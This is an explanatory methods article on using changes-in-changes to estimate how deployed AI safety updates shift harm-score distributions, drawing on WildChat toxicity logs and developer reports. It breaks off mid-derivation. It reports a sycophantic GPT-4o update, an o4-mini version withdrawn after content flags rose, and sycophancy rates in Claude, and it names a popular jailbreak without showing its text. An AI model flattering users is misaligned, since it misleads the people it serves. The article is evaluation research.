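# Using changes-in-changes to estimate how a deployed safety update shifts the distribution of harmful outputs

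## The problem of judging a safety update from before-and-after data

Changes-in-changes is a statistical method for estimating how an intervention changed the whole distribution of an outcome, while more familiar methods estimate only the change in its average. The economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced it in 2006 as a generalisation of difference-in-differences, a standard tool for evaluating laws and public programmes. Both methods compare a group that received the intervention with one that did not, before and after it took effect. Here the intervention is a safety update, which is a change to a deployed AI model or its filters intended to reduce harmful outputs. The outcome is a harm score, a number that a human, a classifier or a grader model assigns to one output or conversation, with higher numbers meaning more harm.

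A difference between the scores from the weeks before and after such an update may not come from the update alone. A chatbot's users and their requests change from month to month, and the scoring tool may change too. The public logs of one pair of chatbots illustrate how hard it is to separate these causes.

### A drop in toxicity in the summer of 2023

Zhao, Ren and colleagues, in *(InThe)WildChat*, offered the public free access to two chatbots in exchange for consent to record the conversations. One chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users needed no account. Between 10 April and 9 November 2023, the team collected 652,139 complete conversations, containing about 1.65 million exchanges, from 191,256 users, as estimated by counting IP addresses.

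The team then ran two classifiers, the OpenAI Moderation API and Detoxify, over every user message and reply. The Moderation API covers hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Detoxify covers a slightly different list, including threats, insults and obscenity, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues treated scores above 0.1 as toxic, a cut-off they picked after initial experiments.

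In April and May, a larger share of replies than of user messages was classified as toxic. After June, the toxic share of replies fell sharply and stayed below that of user messages. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model update OpenAI made on 27 June was responsible. Their caution is warranted because the toxicity of user messages and replies moved together. They hypothesize that users who meet a refusal stop sending toxic prompts, in which case the cleaner prompts are partly an effect of the update. But people with toxic requests may also have left over the summer for unrelated reasons, and the replies would then have improved even without the update. The reversal in order is some evidence that the update had an effect, since a simple loss of toxic users should lower both shares without obviously reversing their order, but it doesn't tell us how large that effect was.

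The use of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, also changes over time. Many of the jailbreaks in the logs were exact copies of text then circulating online. The most common one, Narotica, occurred 3,903 times from only 211 IP addresses, and about 62% of the replies to it were toxic. Those replies made up roughly 2% of all toxic replies in the record, so the rise and fall of one popular jailbreak is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though a burst of its use within one month could distort the trend.

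The toxicity measurements are less reliable than a monthly chart suggests. Detoxify flagged 8.56% of user messages and the Moderation API flagged 6.70%, but only 4.44% were flagged by both, which is 51.87% of Detoxify's flags and 66.26% of the API's. Zhao and colleagues checked the disputed messages by hand and found that those flagged by only one classifier were also toxic, so each classifier was missing toxic messages that the other caught. The choice of classifier also affects how toxic the model appears relative to its users. By the API's count, toxic replies were nearly as common as toxic user messages (6.25% against 6.70%), while by Detoxify's count they were a little over half as common (4.88% against 8.56%). The API categorized 88.51% of the toxic user messages as sexual, so the logs provide much more evidence about any June 2023 change in sexual content than about changes in threats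 or self-harm.

### Which service changed model

OpenAI announced the update in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). On 27 June, every application that called a model by its general name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4, would move automatically to the new June version, while applications that named a dated version, such as gpt-4-0314, would stay on that version.

The model versions recorded for the WildChat logs include both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4, they include the March version but not the June one. This suggests that only the GPT-3.5 service changed model on 27 June, while the GPT-4 service kept the same model through the summer. This is an inference from version labels, and nobody seems to have published it. If it holds, the GPT-4 service is a candidate comparison group, because its conversations came through the same host in the same months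 and were scored by the same classifiers, but its model did not change. Zhao and colleagues did not use it that way, and their monthly chart does not separate the two services. The comparison would be imperfect in any case, since people chose which chatbot to use and could switch.

OpenAI advertised the June models as offering function calling (the ability to return structured requests that other software can execute) and, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, closer adherence to developers' instructions. It did not present them as a safety update. In a note added in July, the company listed refusal behaviour among the many things it tries to improve in new versions, and acknowledged that performance on some tasks may get worse. The best-known public example of a safety improvement in chat logs may therefore be a side effect of a product release.

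### What an average hides

Zhao and colleagues reported the share of messages above a cut-off, and most developers do the same or report an average. Either way, a single number summarizes the whole distribution, which is how often each score occurs. Quantiles give more information about the distribution. The 99th percentile, for instance, is the score that 99% of conversations do not exceed, and the median is the 50th percentile.

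Suppose that 1,000 conversations would have had the scores in the first column below, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a developer could choose between two updates.

| | No update | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 900 harmless conversations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of 90 mildly harmful conversations | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Score of 10 severely harmful conversations | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Mean score | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
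| 95th percentile | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 99.5th percentile | 90 | 90 | 45 |

Both updates lower the mean by 0.45. Update A halves the mild harm and leaves the worst 1% of conversations unchanged, while Update B halves the harm in the worst 1% and leaves the rest unchanged. Anyone worried about suicide or violence would want to know which of these changes had happened, but they couldn't tell from the mean.

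Measuring the share of outputs above a cut-off does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the cut-off chosen. With a cut-off of 50, Update A has no effect on the share and Update B reduces it to zero. With a cut-off of 7, Update A reduces the share from 10% to 1% and Update B has no effect. A quantile effect is the gap between the two distributions at a given rank. For Update A, it is −5 at the 95th percentile and zero at the 99.5th. For Update B, it is zero at the 95th percentile and −45 at the 99.5th.

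Real harm scores behave like this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. The possible ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe. In figures Anthropic published alongside the paper, the potential for distorted action was mild in about 1 in 47 conversations, moderate in 1 in 113 and severe in 1 in 6,000. For distorted beliefs, the rates were 1 in 60, 1 in 245 and 1 in 1,300. If the four levels are scored from 0 to 3, distorted action has a mean about 45% higher than distorted belief, but its severe form is between four and five times rarer. Someone who cares about the severe cases would therefore rank the two problems in the opposite order from their averages.

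### Difference-in-differences

To say that an update caused a change is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. That second quantity is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it for the group that received the update. Difference-in-differences estimates it by borrowing the change over time from a comparison group. Suppose that classifiers flagged these shares of replies:

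| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group (received the update) | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Comparison group (did not) | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The treated group improved by 1.5 percentage points. The comparison group improved by 0.5 points with no update at all, perhaps because a jailbreak had gone out of fashion. The method assumes that the treated group would have improved by the same 0.5 points on its own, so its counterfactual rate is 3.5%, and the estimated effect of the update is

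(2.5 − 4.0) − (0.5 − 1.0) = −1.0 percentage point.

The assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update is called parallel trends. The result depends on whether that change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The comparison group's rate fell by half a point, which was also half of its starting value. If background changes halve the rate of harm in every group, the treated group would have reached 2.0% without the update, and the observed 2.5% means that the update made things *worse*. Assuming equal changes in percentage points gives the opposite sign from the same four numbers. An analyst may have good reasons to prefer one scale over the other for wages or hospital admissions, but rarely has such reasons for a classifier's score between 0 and 1.

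Changes-in-changes addresses both weaknesses. It estimates the treated group's whole counterfactual distribution instead of just its mean, so it can estimate the effect at each quantile. It requires assumptions of its own, but they do not depend on whether one works with the score, its logarithm or any other rescaling that preserves order.

Neither method requires the same users in both periods. Panel data follow the same users over time, while repeated cross-sections are fresh samples from each period, with no link between individual records. Conversation logs are usually closer to repeated cross-sections. WildChat certainly is, since an IP address doesn't reliably identify a person. Repeated cross-sections can show that the 99th percentile of harm fell, but not whether the people who used to have the worst conversations now have better ones or have left.

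### What developers have reported

Developers have published a good many before-and-after figures since 2025. They differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an October update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, reduced the rate of replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines by 65% in challenging conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and by about 80% where users showed emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also reports a 65% reduction for self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI introduced additional safeguards alongside the new model, so that reduction cannot be attributed to the model alone. The baseline model was the 15 August version. These estimates concern live use, the setting of interest, but OpenAI does not say that the conversations before and after the update were comparable,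 and it gives no starting rates. It does warn that its estimates of how common such conversations are may change with its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a small change in the detector can change the result a lot.

The same publication gives scores for the August and October models on fixed sets of difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Failures therefore fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, compared with 65%, 65% and 80% in live use. Both sets of figures show improvement, but by different amounts, as one would expect. OpenAI selected the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and a fix aimed at known weaknesses should look best on a test that targets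 those weaknesses.

A fixed test can at least show where an update did not help. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (its safety report for the model), OpenAI scored the August and October versions by category on the same set of hard prompts, with 1 as a perfect score. The score for sexually exploitative content rose from 0.785 to 0.910, and the score for threatening harassment rose from 0.653 to 0.706. The extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. A single overall score would have hidden this drop, though it is small and may be noise.

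Scores from such tests cannot be meaningfully compared over longer periods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards because policies, graders and datasets have changed. OpenAI also runs these tests without the filters and other safeguards used with the deployed model, so the scores would not reflect an update to the filters.

OpenAI has since moved towards prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about 1 violation in 2,100. This form of replay holds the users and their prompts fixed, but it leaves out the other safeguards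 and any changes in how users behave with the new model. OpenAI also lists drift in the traffic and the difficulty of recreating the original context as limitations.

OpenAI simulated its coding agent, Codex, working on internal tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and found about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a matched set. This is one of the few published figures on the upper part of a harm distribution. OpenAI cautions that its employees use Codex differently from the public.

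A shift in the mix of topics can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear). According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because the rates differ so much by topic, the overall rate can change even if the model doesn't. For example, if relationships went from 10% to 20% of these conversations, and the sycophancy rate stayed at 25% for relationships and 7% for everything else, the overall rate would rise by nearly two percentage points.

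Something similar may explain a trend that runs opposite to the one in WildChat. Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, mainly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, though a reader who credits OpenAI's June 2023 update with the fall in toxicity because of its timing should, by the same logic, do so. Anthropic suggests that the user base may have changed, or the kind of person who leaves feedback, or that people had grown more comfortable bringing vulnerable subjects to an AI. Better models may also draw fewer complaints about basic failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The company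 could not check its full traffic because it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period.

None of these reports includes a group of users who did not receive the update during the same weeks. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an application of changes-in-changes to a deployed language model either. The two services in the public WildChat logs would be an obvious place to try the method.

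## Choosing a comparison group when every user gets the update

Changes-in-changes needs a comparison group of users from the same weeks as the treated group who did not receive the update. Economists can often find such a group because a new law or programme tends to start in one state or school district and not in its neighbours. A chatbot developer may give every user the new model within a day or two, and then has to find a less obvious comparison group.

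Not every untreated group is a suitable comparison. Athey and Imbens (2002), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models*, assume that without the intervention an outcome would depend only on an unobserved characteristic and the period. For a conversation, that characteristic is its latent risk, or tendency to produce harm. The two groups may have very different mixes of latent risk, but each group's mix must stay the same over time, and in any one period a given level of risk must produce the same untreated score in both groups. Untreated scores then change over time only because the same level of risk produces a different score, and an analyst can observe that change in the comparison group.

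### When both groups receive the update

Suppose an analyst overlooks the fact that both groups received the update. Scores in each group spread evenly over these ranges:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group taken as treated | 0 to 20 | 0 to 10 |
| Group taken as comparison | 0 to 40 | 0 to 20 |

In the comparison group the score at every rank halves, so a 16 becomes an 8. Applying the same change to the treated group's earlier scores gives a counterfactual range of 0 to 10, which is also what the analyst observes. The estimated effect is therefore zero at every quantile. (The group with the wider range has to be the comparison group, because the method cannot convert scores that never occur there.)

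The true effect could be almost anything. If nothing else changed, the update halved every score. If a new jailbreak would otherwise have doubled the scores, the update cut them to a quarter of what they would have been. If harmful requests were becoming less common and the scores would have fallen to a quarter on their own, the update doubled them. All three scenarios produce the same four distributions, so a larger sample would not distinguish them. Statisticians say that the effect is not identified.

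Difference-in-differences does no better here. The treated group's mean falls from 10 to 5 and the comparison group's falls from 20 to 10, so the estimate is +5. That would make the update look harmful even though it may have halved every score. Changes-in-changes can also give a non-zero estimate if the update worked better in one group than in the other, and an analyst could easily mistake that difference for the effect of the update.

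### Before-and-after data alone

Without a comparison group, the analyst has only the treated group's scores from before and after the update. The difference between the two distributions equals the update's effect only if the distribution would have stayed the same without it, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot.

*Beyond Parallel Trends* (Callaway, Dyal and colleagues, 2025) shows that flat average scores in every comparison group justify a simple before-and-after estimate under the assumptions of difference-in-differences, but not under those of changes-in-changes. Suppose that scores in an untreated group spread evenly from 10 to 30 before the update date and from 0 to 40 after it. The mean is 20 both times, but high scores have risen and low scores have fallen. A treated group with scores spread evenly from 20 to 30 would have moved to between 20 and 40 without the update, and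 its mean would have risen from 25 to 30. If the observed mean stays at 25, the before-and-after estimate is zero and the true effect is −5. To justify the before-and-after estimate under changes-in-changes, the analyst would need to know that the comparison group's scores stayed the same at every rank, at least over the treated group's range of scores.

The assumption is easier to believe over a few days than over several months. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Slow changes in the user base are unlikely to explain such a quick increase, though a new release can attract people who want to test its limits. A withdrawal also provides a second before-and-after comparison. If flags had dropped once the old version returned,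 background changes could explain the pattern only if they had coincided with both the deployment and the withdrawal. The release note gives no figures for the increase or for any later drop.

### Customers on a pinned model version

Companies that use a developer's models through an API, an interface for other software, can often stay on a dated version while the chatbot changes, as with OpenAI's June 2023 update. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, in a change aimed at users in distress, API customers could keep using a version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT but made no change to the API.

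Only the developer can see both kinds of traffic, but a company with its own chat product can run the same comparison on a smaller scale by moving part of its traffic to the new version and scoring the outputs from both parts.

Customers may receive an update even when the model name they use stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes an alias, chat-latest, that follows the model in ChatGPT and last changed on 24 November 2026, so customers who use it belong in the treated group. In May 2026 the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API together. In September it fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which changed their performance on visual tasks under the same names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. These changes make an OpenAI employee's assurance that API models "are static", quoted in Willison (2023), too simple a description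 of the service in 2026. The image fix would hardly affect a study of text conversations, but an analyst should read the changelog for the whole study period before assuming that customers on a pinned version kept an unchanged model.

Pinned versions also expire. A customer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes an OpenAI notice that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 10 December 2026. OpenAI announces shutdowns in advance, so more attentive customers may stop using a version early, which would change the mix of customers who remain on it.

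The most serious difficulty is that API traffic rarely resembles a public chatbot's. The method allows for a lower average risk, but customers also add their own instructions and filters, so the same request may produce a different score in their products than in ChatGPT. Background changes may not affect these products either. For example, a jailbreak that spreads among ChatGPT users is of little use against an airline's booking assistant. The chatbot may also have its own safety layers. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying in September 2025 that OpenAI had begun testing a system that moves sensitive messages to a more careful model. With the October update, the company started sending some of these messages to the newly trained GPT-5 Instant instead. A comparison with pinned customers would therefore measure the combined effect of the new training and the new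 routing. The best candidates for the comparison group are customers who run general-purpose chat products with few filters of their own.

### A held-back share of traffic

A developer can create a comparison group by leaving some users on the old version. It can get much the same data by giving the new version to a few users early, as OpenAI does in its A/B tests (trials that compare two versions on separate sets of users).

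OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test that failed to catch a problem. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company looked at their thumbs up and down, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model, though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and it proved noticeably sycophantic. The company later acknowledged that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. The groups needed for a good estimate existed, but nobody had scored their conversations for sycophancy. The full release ran from 24 to 25 April and apparently left no users on the old version for a later comparison.

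If the developer picks the held-back users at random, it should compare the two groups' post-update scores directly instead of using changes-in-changes. Random selection gives both groups the same expected mix of users and prompts, so the held-back group's distribution is an estimate of the counterfactual. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the mix of latent risk is stable over time, or that a single hidden characteristic determines the scores. The direct comparison is also more precise, because changes-in-changes estimates the same counterfactual from three samples (both groups before the update and the held-back group after it), each of which adds sampling error. If the samples are independent and of equal size, the variance of an estimated counterfactual quantile is about three times as large with changes-in-changes as with the direct comparison.

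A group that the developer did not choose at random may still be similar enough for a direct comparison. Callaway and colleagues prove that if two groups had the same distribution of outcomes just before the treatment, the difference in their means afterwards is the average effect on the treated. This holds under the assumptions of either difference-in-differences, changes-in-changes or a third method that matches people on earlier outcomes. The proof does not extend to cases where several hidden traits affect outcomes, which randomisation would balance. For example, one group's high scores might come from a few skilled jailbreakers and another's from many distressed users. Their distributions could match in March and diverge in April, when a new jailbreak appears.

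Some users will escape their assignment, for instance by opening a second account. *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (Picchetti, 2026) studies panel data with such imperfect take-up. The usual estimate divides the difference between the groups' changes in outcome by the difference between their changes in exposure. When every unit has the same chance of assignment, this estimate recovers the average effect on those whose exposure follows their assignment, with no assumption about trends. The assignment must affect outcomes only through exposure, and must not cause anyone to avoid a treatment they would otherwise have received. Unequal chances can bias the estimate, for example if a developer holds back more free users than paying ones and the two groups were on different trends. But the developer knows the chances it used and can correct for them. Picchetti illustrates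 the problem with Oregon's lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid, in which a person's chance of selection depended on household size.

The developer should assign whole accounts rather than single messages, because a reply from the old model can affect what the user asks next. It must also decide how long to leave people with a model it believes is more harmful. Measuring rare harms requires a large group. At the rate of 1 in 6,000 that Anthropic's data showed for severe distorted action, 60,000 held-back conversations would include about ten severe cases. An early random release to a small share of users is easier to defend than a late holdback, since everyone else would have been waiting for the update anyway.

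### Release by plan or region

Developers often release a model to some customers before others for commercial or legal reasons. These delays can provide a comparison group without a deliberate experiment, though usually for only a few weeks. The developer has the records needed to use such a group, but outsiders would need conversations labelled by plan or country and the exact date each group got the update.

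When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, most paying users got it immediately, while Enterprise and Edu customers got it some weeks later. GPT-5.6 Sol went only to eligible paid plans in July 2026. Free users make a doubtful comparison group for such a release because the plans already offered different models. In March 2026, for example, free users who chose the "Thinking" feature got the small GPT-5.4 mini, while paying users got it only after using up their allowance of the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking. The same request could therefore produce different scores on the two plans even before the update. Enterprise customers may have had the same models as other paying users, but their employees are less likely to talk to a chatbot about personal problems at night.

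Regional delays avoid some of these problems because people on the same plan may use the same model in both places. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 and automatically applying extra safeguards to them on 20 January 2026. It planned to extend this to the European Union "in the coming weeks". Until then, EU accounts could have served as a comparison group for this safety measure.

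Regional comparisons can mislead because each region has its own news, school holidays and laws. A widely reported suicide in one country could raise the scores there in the same week as the update. With only one region on each side, an analyst cannot separate the effect of such an event from the effect of the update. OpenAI delayed the European release because of regional requirements, so an analyst would also have to check whether those requirements led to other changes in the service.

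### Another company's service

Users of a rival chatbot can also serve as the comparison group, since they did not receive the update. Developers do not normally see each other's logs, so this comparison suits outside researchers who collect conversations from several services. They can get these conversations from volunteers or by offering free access to the models through the companies' APIs, as WildChat did with OpenAI's. The researchers must score all the services with the same classifier.

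A rival's model can serve as the comparison even if it is not equally safe. The method assumes that, if neither company had changed anything, conversations with equal scores before the update date would have moved to equal scores after it on both services. General shifts in use, such as those caused by a school term or a frightening news story, might meet this condition, but jailbreaks often won't, because a prompt that works on one company's model may fail on another's.

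The rival's own updates also limit the comparison. The model behind OpenAI's chat-latest alias changed on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A researcher using ChatGPT as the untreated service for another company's update therefore had windows of about nine and seven weeks, or shorter ones if filters or instructions also changed. People who switch services because of the update would also spoil the comparison. Researchers sometimes combine several imperfect rivals into a weighted comparison group, called a synthetic control, but weighting cannot remove the effect of an update that all of them made in the same month.

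### Harm categories the update did not target

An outsider with the logs of only one service can still use one kind of harm as a comparison for another. OpenAI aimed its October 2025 update at conversations about distress, so conversations about extremism might show how scores were changing for other reasons. Both groups of conversations come from the same users, weeks and model. The analyst needs a reliable topic label for each conversation and must exclude conversations that fall into both categories.

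This approach assumes that the update did not affect the comparison category, which is hard to guarantee when developers retrain a whole model. The o4-mini version that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 was meant to improve reply length, but content flags rose. In the fixed tests of the October update, results also improved for sexually exploitative content but barely changed for extremism, so extremism would be the safer comparison category. The analyst will underestimate the update's benefit if it also reduces harm in the comparison category, because part of that benefit will be attributed to background change, and will overestimate it if the update increases harm there.

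The two categories must also share a scale and a trend. A score of 0.3 for extremism may not mean the same as 0.3 for self-harm, and different events affect the two topics. For example, an election may increase extremism scores, while exam season may increase self-harm scores. Using another category is probably the weakest of the five options, but it is often the only one available to someone without access to a developer's records.

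### Groups that differ only in how many people are exposed

The release of age prediction raised the share of protected accounts outside the EU, while the share inside the EU should have stayed about the same. Neither region is fully treated or fully untreated. Most accounts outside the EU belong to adults and saw no change, and teenagers in both regions who gave their age at sign-up already had the safeguards.

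Economists call this a fuzzy design, and *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015) extends changes-in-changes to cover it. The resulting estimate applies to the "switchers", the units in the treated group that go from untreated to treated between the two periods. Here the switchers are accounts outside the EU that gained the safeguards through age prediction, including those of adults whom the system misjudged. The estimate does not apply to European users or to teenagers who already had the safeguards.

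The calculation separates protected from unprotected accounts:

1. In the comparison region, find how the score at each rank changed over time, once for protected accounts and once for unprotected ones.
2. Apply these two changes to the earlier scores of protected and unprotected accounts in the treated region. The result is the distribution that each set would have had in the later period if no account had switched.
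3. Subtract the mean of these predicted scores from the mean observed after the release, and divide by the increase in the share of protected accounts.

For example, suppose the share rises from 5% to 15% in the treated region and stays at 5% in the EU. If the predicted mean is 4.0 and the observed mean is 3.7, the average effect on the switchers is (3.7 − 4.0) / 0.10 = −3 points. Dividing by 0.10 multiplies any error in the two means by ten, so designs in which few people switch need a lot of data.

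Quantile effects take one more step. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of protected accounts in the treated region before and after. Among the accounts protected after the release, some are switchers and the rest already had the safeguards. Write G₁(y) for the observed share of all these accounts with scores up to y, and H₁(y) for the predicted share among those that were protected already. Removing the second set leaves the switchers' distribution with the safeguards:

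F₁(y) = [p₁G₁(y) − p₀H₁(y)] / (p₁ − p₀).

The unprotected accounts, with G₀ and H₀ defined in the same way, give the switchers' distribution without the safeguards:

F₀(y) = [(1 − p₀)H₀(y) − (1 − p₁)G₀(y)] / (p₁ − p₀).

The quantile effects are the gaps between F₁ and F₀ at each rank.

The more familiar approach divides the difference-in-differences of the scores by the difference-in-differences of exposure. It can be badly wrong when effects vary, as two numerical examples by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show, translated here into harm scores. In the first, a safeguard lowers scores by 1 point in the treated group and by 2 in the comparison group. If exposure rises by 40 percentage points in the treated group and by 20 in the comparison group, both means fall by 0.4 and the estimated effect is zero. In the second, a safeguard has no effect in the first period and lowers every score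 by 1 point in the second, perhaps because the developer has improved it. Exposure rises from 20% to 50% in the treated group and stays at 80% in the comparison group. The estimate is then +1, so the safeguard appears to raise harm scores by 1 point.

The fuzzy version of changes-in-changes avoids both errors but requires strong assumptions. The mix of latent risk must stay stable over time, both within each region and among accounts that started with the same protection status. Scores must be continuous and cover the same range in every combination of region, period and status. The comparison region must contain both protected and unprotected accounts, in shares that do not change. If no account in either region was protected at first and none in the comparison region becomes protected later, the ordinary changes-in-changes assumptions are enough to estimate the average effect on all accounts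 that received protection.

If the protected share changes in the comparison region, the protected accounts there are no longer the same mix of people in the two periods, and an analyst can only calculate bounds. Suppose the protected share in the EU rises from 5% to 6%. One in six protected accounts is then new, but nobody knows whether the new ones have the highest scores or the lowest. The 99th percentile among the accounts that were protected all along could lie anywhere between the 82.5th and the 99.2nd percentile of all protected accounts in the second period. A change of one percentage point can therefore leave very little information about the worst conversations. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille had a similar problem when they re-examined a study of schooling and wages in Indonesia. Schooling had risen substantially in the original control districts, which made their bounds too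 wide to be useful, so they formed a new control group of districts where schooling had not changed.

For age prediction, the comparison group stopped being stable no later than the start of the European release. The treatment itself changed later. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced on 18 August that accounts estimated or stated to belong to teenagers would move automatically to a separate version with stronger protections. An account's age category can also change, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so an analyst should record the protection status at the time of each conversation rather than rely on the account's current label.

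### Several levels of protection

Developers often release safety measures together, as OpenAI did in October 2025 with a new model and additional safeguards for self-harm. Suppose some users had received neither, some only the new model, and some both.

*Changes-in-Changes for Discrete Treatment* (Boussim, 2024) extends the method to treatments with several levels, such as a new model with or without additional safeguards. It starts from a period in which nobody has received any treatment. If each group's place in the ranking of untreated scores stays stable over time, an analyst can estimate the effect of each level, compared with no treatment, on the users who received it. This gives one estimate for users who got only the new model and another for users who got both the model and the safeguards. The difference between the two estimates does not isolate the effect of the safeguards, because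 the two sets of users may differ. A developer would probably give the safeguards to the people at greatest risk.

Comparing two levels of treatment for the same users requires the stronger assumption that the groups' ranking is also stable for the scores they would have had under each level. The earlier period offers no direct evidence for this, since nobody had yet received any of the levels.

When the levels have a natural order and people in both groups already had some of them, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that their fuzzy estimate becomes a weighted average of the effects of moving up one level. Each step's weight is proportional to the increase in the share of the treated group that reaches it. If the share of the treated group with at least the new model rises by 30 percentage points and the share with the extra safeguards rises by 10, the first step gets three quarters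 of the weight and the second gets one quarter. The comparison group's share at each level must again stay fixed, or the analyst can get only bounds. If the share of the treated group reaching some level falls, that step gets a negative weight, so the average can have the wrong sign even when every step reduces harm.

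## How changes-in-changes builds the missing distribution

An analyst with a comparison group has four sets of harm scores: the treated group's and the comparison group's, each from before and after the update date. Changes-in-changes uses all but the treated group's post-update scores to construct the distribution of scores that group would have had after that date without the update. The analyst then compares this counterfactual distribution, rank by rank, with the treated group's actual post-update scores.

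The same example runs through this whole section. Scores spread evenly over these ranges:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 0 to 20 | 0 to 24 |
| Comparison group | 0 to 40 | 0 to 60 |

Harm rose in both groups, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the update look harmful. Whether the update helped depends on how much the treated group's scores would have risen without it.

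### The model

Athey and Imbens write their model of untreated scores as a formula. With U for a conversation's latent risk and T for the period, 0 before the update date and 1 after it, the score without the update is

Y = h(U, T).

The function h turns latent risk into a score. It is the same for both groups but can change a lot between periods, for instance because a new jailbreak makes only determined users more successful.

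Latent risk has to cover everything that makes one conversation more harmful than another. That includes the request, the user's persistence, and chance, because a chatbot generates its replies partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

The function must increase strictly with latent risk in both periods. Latent risk has no units, so in a single period an analyst could meet this requirement by defining it as a conversation's rank. The assumption is restrictive because the same order must hold in both periods. Suppose that requests for extremist propaganda drew worse replies than requests for crash diets in March, and that the order reversed in April for reasons unrelated to the update. Then no single measure of latent risk could explain the scores in both months. A strict increase also rules out ties, which is a problem when a grader gives most conversations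 a score of exactly zero. The derivation below assumes continuous scores, and discrete scores need a modified model.

For a chatbot, the hardest assumption to defend is probably that each group's mix of latent risk stays the same over time. (Athey and Imbens also describe a reversed model, in which the mix may change over time but must be the same in both groups.)

The comparison group must also include every level of latent risk that occurs in the treated group. The example meets this condition because the treated group's earlier scores, from 0 to 20, lie inside the comparison group's range of 0 to 40.

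*Parallel Trends as a Spectrum* (Schindl, Fry and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the treatment has no effect before it begins. If a developer announced a stricter model two weeks before release and some users rushed to exploit the old one, the "before" period should end at the announcement.

None of these assumptions concerns the scores with the update. The update may help some conversations and harm others, or completely change their order, and the counterfactual distribution will still be correct.

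### From three distributions to a fourth

F₁₀(y) is the share of conversations with scores up to y in the treated group before the update. The first index is the group (1 for treated, 0 for comparison) and the second is the period (1 for after, 0 for before). The inverse function takes a share and returns a score, so F₁₀⁻¹(0.9) is the treated group's 90th percentile before the update. In the example, F₀₀(y) = y/40, F₀₁(y) = y/60 and F₁₀(y) = y/20.

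The derivation takes four steps:

1. Because h is increasing, an untreated conversation scores at most y exactly when its latent risk is at most h⁻¹(y, t), the level of risk that produces a score of y in period t. Let L₀(u) be the share of the comparison group with latent risk up to u. Then F₀₀(y) = L₀(h⁻¹(y, 0)) and F₀₁(y) = L₀(h⁻¹(y, 1)). The same L₀ appears in both because the mix of risk is stable.
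2. Now follow one level of risk, u, through the comparison group. It produces a score of h(u, 0) before the date and h(u, 1) after it. By the first step, F₀₀(h(u, 0)) = L₀(u) = F₀₁(h(u, 1)), so the two scores have the same rank.
3. The analyst can therefore convert any earlier score into the later score that the same risk would produce, without ever measuring the risk. The conversion is the quantile-quantile map, k(y) = F₀₁⁻¹(F₀₀(y)). In the example, k(y) = 60 × y/40 = 1.5y.
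4. Since h is the same in both groups, the map also applies to the treated group. A counterfactual score is at most y when the earlier score was at most F₀₀⁻¹(F₀₁(y)), which is the map in reverse. The share of counterfactual scores up to y is therefore

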